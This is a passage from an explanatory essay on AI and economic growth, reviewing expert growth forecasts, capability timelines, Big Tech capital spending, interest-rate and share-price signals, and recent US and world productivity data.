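Trammell and Patel think a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026) questions this in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* and separates several issues that their argument combines, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax on capital. The tax would have to be global because owners could otherwise move their machines abroad. International agreement also matters because a country whose citizens owned few machines would have little capital income to share, however generous its government.

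Even a generous cash transfer might not buy enough of what was scarce. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) objects to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a tiny share of an astronomically large GDP would still be a fortune. It argues that if growth took place mainly in the virtual world while food stayed scarce, food prices could rise until that share bought very little. Housing prices could rise in the same way if owners of the machines bid for the same land as everyone else.

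Korinek therefore suggests giving people restricted property rights as well as a regular income. A family with permanent rights to its home and some energy could keep using them however much prices rose. The rights would protect the family better than cash of the same value, provided it couldn't sell them when someone made a tempting offer.

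## What forecasts, markets and economic data show so far

GDP figures would give little warning of explosive growth, because a small machine sector can double several times before it adds much to total output. Forecasts, company spending and bond prices might give earlier warning, because they depend on what people expect.

### What economists and AI experts forecast

The most detailed survey of these expectations is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

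Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

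The table shows median forecasts of annual US growth, averaged over five years. "AI experts" combines the company and policy groups.

| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
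| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' 3.5 percent is the most surprising figure, because it describes a period about 15 years after AI has overtaken people at most tasks. It is so low partly because economists expect slow adoption. Even with rapid progress, they think AI will assist with only 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. They also mention ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

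Karger and colleagues attribute about 84 percent of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16 percent arises because economists expect different growth from the same level of AI ability, and only 0.3 percent because they disagree about how likely each level is. This contradicts Cunningham, who concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will get.

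However, the last share could hardly have been large, because economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 differ little across the three scenarios, at 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent. Moving 25 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress therefore raises expected growth by only a third of a point. If economists expected rapid progress to bring 30 percent growth, the same move would add 7 points. The survey is good evidence that many economists would still expect modest growth if they became convinced that very capable AI was coming. A related panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

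The survey is less informative about the views of people who expect explosive growth. Few respondents worked at AI companies, and the analysis of variation capped growth at 10 percent, although some experts had forecast much more. The rapid scenario also assumes less than full automation, and many respondents assumed that robots would lag behind software. The survey website displayed past growth prominently, which may have biased answers towards it. Forecasters who rely on the historical record would probably give similar answers even a few years before explosive growth began, so their agreement on 2.5 percent is weak evidence against it.

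The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports somewhat higher forecasts from a later survey, conducted in June and July 2026. The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and saw a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent or more. The survey used a different panel, so the higher forecasts don't show that economists have changed their minds. For developing countries, the median forecast was close to 6 percent, about the rate they achieved in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

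EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports another of the institute's findings, that roughly four in five people in every group thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030. The $44 trillion figure comes from Jack Clark of Anthropic, who called it outlandish but possible under conditions resembling a singularity. U.S. GDP is about $32 trillion today, so reaching $44 trillion by 2030 would take growth of 8 or 9 percent a year.

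### Growth forecasts and capability forecasts

The estimates in Cunningham's list range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to Epoch AI's 30 percent, a more than 400-fold difference. Most are near the bottom of that range, but they are not independent. The IMF's estimate for Europe, 0.2 points a year, uses almost exactly Acemoglu's figures for the share of tasks affected, the share worth automating and the saving per task. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which gets 0.15 points, also assumes that 23 percent of the affected tasks are worth automating. If that figure is out of date, all three estimates are too low. Some higher estimates are linked too. The Bank for International Settlements finds that AI could make GDP almost 30 percent larger after ten years, but it assumes 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year, based partly on a Goldman Sachs forecast.

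Moll and Imas collect AI developers' predictions of growth of 10 percent a year or more. These predictions come from interviews, essays and social media posts, so it is hard to check what assumptions about robots, investment or adoption they rest on.

Some AI researchers forecast what AI will be able to do rather than GDP. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the group reported that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.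 They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Such forecasts should lead people to think explosive growth could begin sooner, but they do not predict that it will happen. In Binder's simulation of the build-up, electricity production still takes about four years to double after AI can do every job. AI could therefore meet the group's most demanding test in 2027 while growth stayed below 30 percent for the rest of the decade. An economist's forecast of 3 percent growth in 2029 is compatible with a researcher's forecast that AI will outperform experts by then.

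### What technology firms' spending implies

Companies that spend heavily on AI are betting their own money on its future. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and ask how productive AI would have to be to justify that spending. Their 2026 spending figure is a forecast based mainly on company guidance, and their 2027 figure is their own estimate.

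| Year | Spending | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The five firms spend some of this outside the United States, so the percentages are approximate. For comparison, US telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

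The calculation assumes that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that spending in 2022 only replaced it, which implies a starting stock of 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. If AI then becomes m times as productive, firms want m times as much equipment. They have to buy the extra equipment and keep replacing what wears out, so over the four years from 2024 to 2027 they spend

620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75 × m)

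Actual and expected spending over those years totals $2,452 billion, which gives m = 2.7. AI accounted for about 3 percent of output before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5 percent to GDP. That gain is roughly eight times Acemoglu's ten-year estimate.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that AI productivity has a 50 percent chance of jumping by the same factor again in each of 2029 and 2030.

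| Further jumps | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | Average per year over seven years | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.6% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 6.8% | 39% |

Only the first row comes from the spending data. The 50 percent chances represent maximum uncertainty, and nothing in the companies' accounts supports that number. The middle row falls between the Anthropic Institute's substantial and extreme scenarios, but it doesn't independently confirm either. Even with two jumps, average growth is far below 30 percent a year, although growth would be much faster in the years just after each jump.

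The first row also depends on the companies being right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the one that left too many fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s. Each firm may also be building for a market it expects to dominate, and they can't all succeed. Calculated separately for each firm, the required productivity gain ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

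Spending on this scale is hard to reconcile with the lowest growth forecasts unless the companies are investing far too much. But it doesn't show whether growth will be 4 percent or 30 percent, because firms would build data centres in either case.

### Interest rates and share prices

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that the expectation of explosive growth should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. They add that fear of an AI catastrophe should have the same effect, since people save less if they don't expect to be alive to spend the money.

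The saving formula applied earlier to Binder's machine sector, turned round, shows how large the effect could be:

real interest rate = ρ + η × expected growth

If ρ is 1 percent and η is 1, expected growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. In May 2026, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid 2.7 percent, according to Wachter and Wachter, so investors were not counting on explosive growth.

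Savers could still have thought a boom fairly likely. An extra dollar is worth very little to someone who has become a hundred times richer, so a saver values a bond almost entirely for what it pays if no boom happens. A 20 percent chance of a boom therefore lowers the bond's price by about 20 percent. Over 30 years, that adds only 0.7 percentage points to its yearly return.

| Chance of an enormous boom before the bond matures | Rise in 30-year real rate | Rise in 10-year real rate |
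|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points | 23 points |

A 30-year rate of 2.7 percent is strong evidence that investors don't think a boom is nearly certain. It doesn't reliably rule out that they see a 20 percent chance of one, because government borrowing or a change in monetary policy could easily move the rate by 0.7 points. The 10-year rate is a better test of whether investors expect a boom by the mid-2030s, though it would rise less than the table shows if the boom began only shortly before the bond matured.

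The table also assumes that savers would share in the boom. Workers who expected to lose their wages to machines would save more, which would push interest rates down. In Wachter and Wachter's own model, with moderately cautious investors, their three scenarios raise the safe interest rate by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, because greater uncertainty also makes people save more. Faster growth would make US government debt easier to repay, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of that increase. So the rate might barely move even if investors expected AI to be very important.

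Share prices seem to imply faster growth. S&P 500 companies pay annual dividends of about 1 percent of their share price. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a real return of about 8 percent, so dividends would have to grow by about 7 percent a year. They use this as their long-run growth rate for AI output. The estimate is probably too high, because companies also buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits. If buybacks came to 2 percent of share value a year, the implied growth would be about 5 percent. Both figures are far below 30 percent, and either could reflect a small chance of an enormous boom.

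### Building AI and using it

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. At that rate, output rose by about 1.1 percent during the quarter. The government had revised the figure upwards, partly because of business investment in AI.

Building a data centre adds to GDP as soon as the work is done, whether or not the AI proves useful. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment contributed 0.4 percentage points of the 2.2 percent growth in US GDP over the year to the end of 2025. Without AI investment, companies' investment in equipment would have fallen. The contribution in 2026 is probably larger. The five firms' extra spending this year equals about 1.2 percent of GDP, but some of it goes on imported equipment and foreign data centres, which add nothing to US output.

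Gains from using AI should show up in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 percent in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. So far the data look like the slow-progress scenario in a survey of economists by Karger and colleagues, which gives a 2025 baseline of 1.9 percent. The economists expected productivity growth of 2.0 percent by 2030 if AI progress is slow, 2.5 percent if it is moderate and 3.2 percent if it is rapid.

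This is to be expected at this stage even if AI is extremely useful. By the earlier estimate, people used AI for about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. If it made them 50 percent more productive at that work, total output per hour would be only 0.7 percent higher. That gain would have built up over several years, so ordinary fluctuations could easily hide it.

AI adoption is rising gradually. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, up from 18 percent in late 2025, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. If adoption keeps rising but the share reporting an effect on profit doesn't, that would support the view that firms have to reorganise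 before they gain much.

GDP also leaves out some of the benefit people get from using AI. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. That would be $540 billion a year for every 100 million users, or about 1.7 percent of GDP. The $450 figure is a guess about what users would answer, and the experts expected a minority of heavy users to account for much of the value.

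World figures show no acceleration. *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a forecast of 2.5 percent growth for 2026, the weakest in nearly 20 years outside a recession. Global productivity growth has slowed from 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s to about 0.8 percent in the 2020s, according to World Bank data cited in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026). The same article reports that 54 percent of 94 economists surveyed by the *Financial Times* expected AI to bring significant gains to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years, though "significant" could mean half a percentage point.

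For now, growth depends more on building AI than on using it. In Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), economists thought a US recession was unlikely to start before 2029, and named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of one. A fall in that spending would reduce GDP quickly, but it wouldn't show that explosive growth is impossible. Railways and the internet both survived the crashes of companies that invested in them too early.

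The five firms' spending has nearly doubled in 2026, about as fast as Binder's machine sector would grow. The similarity is superficial, because people still build the data centres and make most of the equipment, and the money comes largely from advertising, online shopping, other software and lenders. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 implies that spending growth will slow to 44 percent, while the $500 billion increase in 2027 that Econbrowser reports from companies' current plans implies about 66 percent. A better sign of approaching explosive growth would be if robot and chip factories kept doubling their output while each new plant needed fewer workers.
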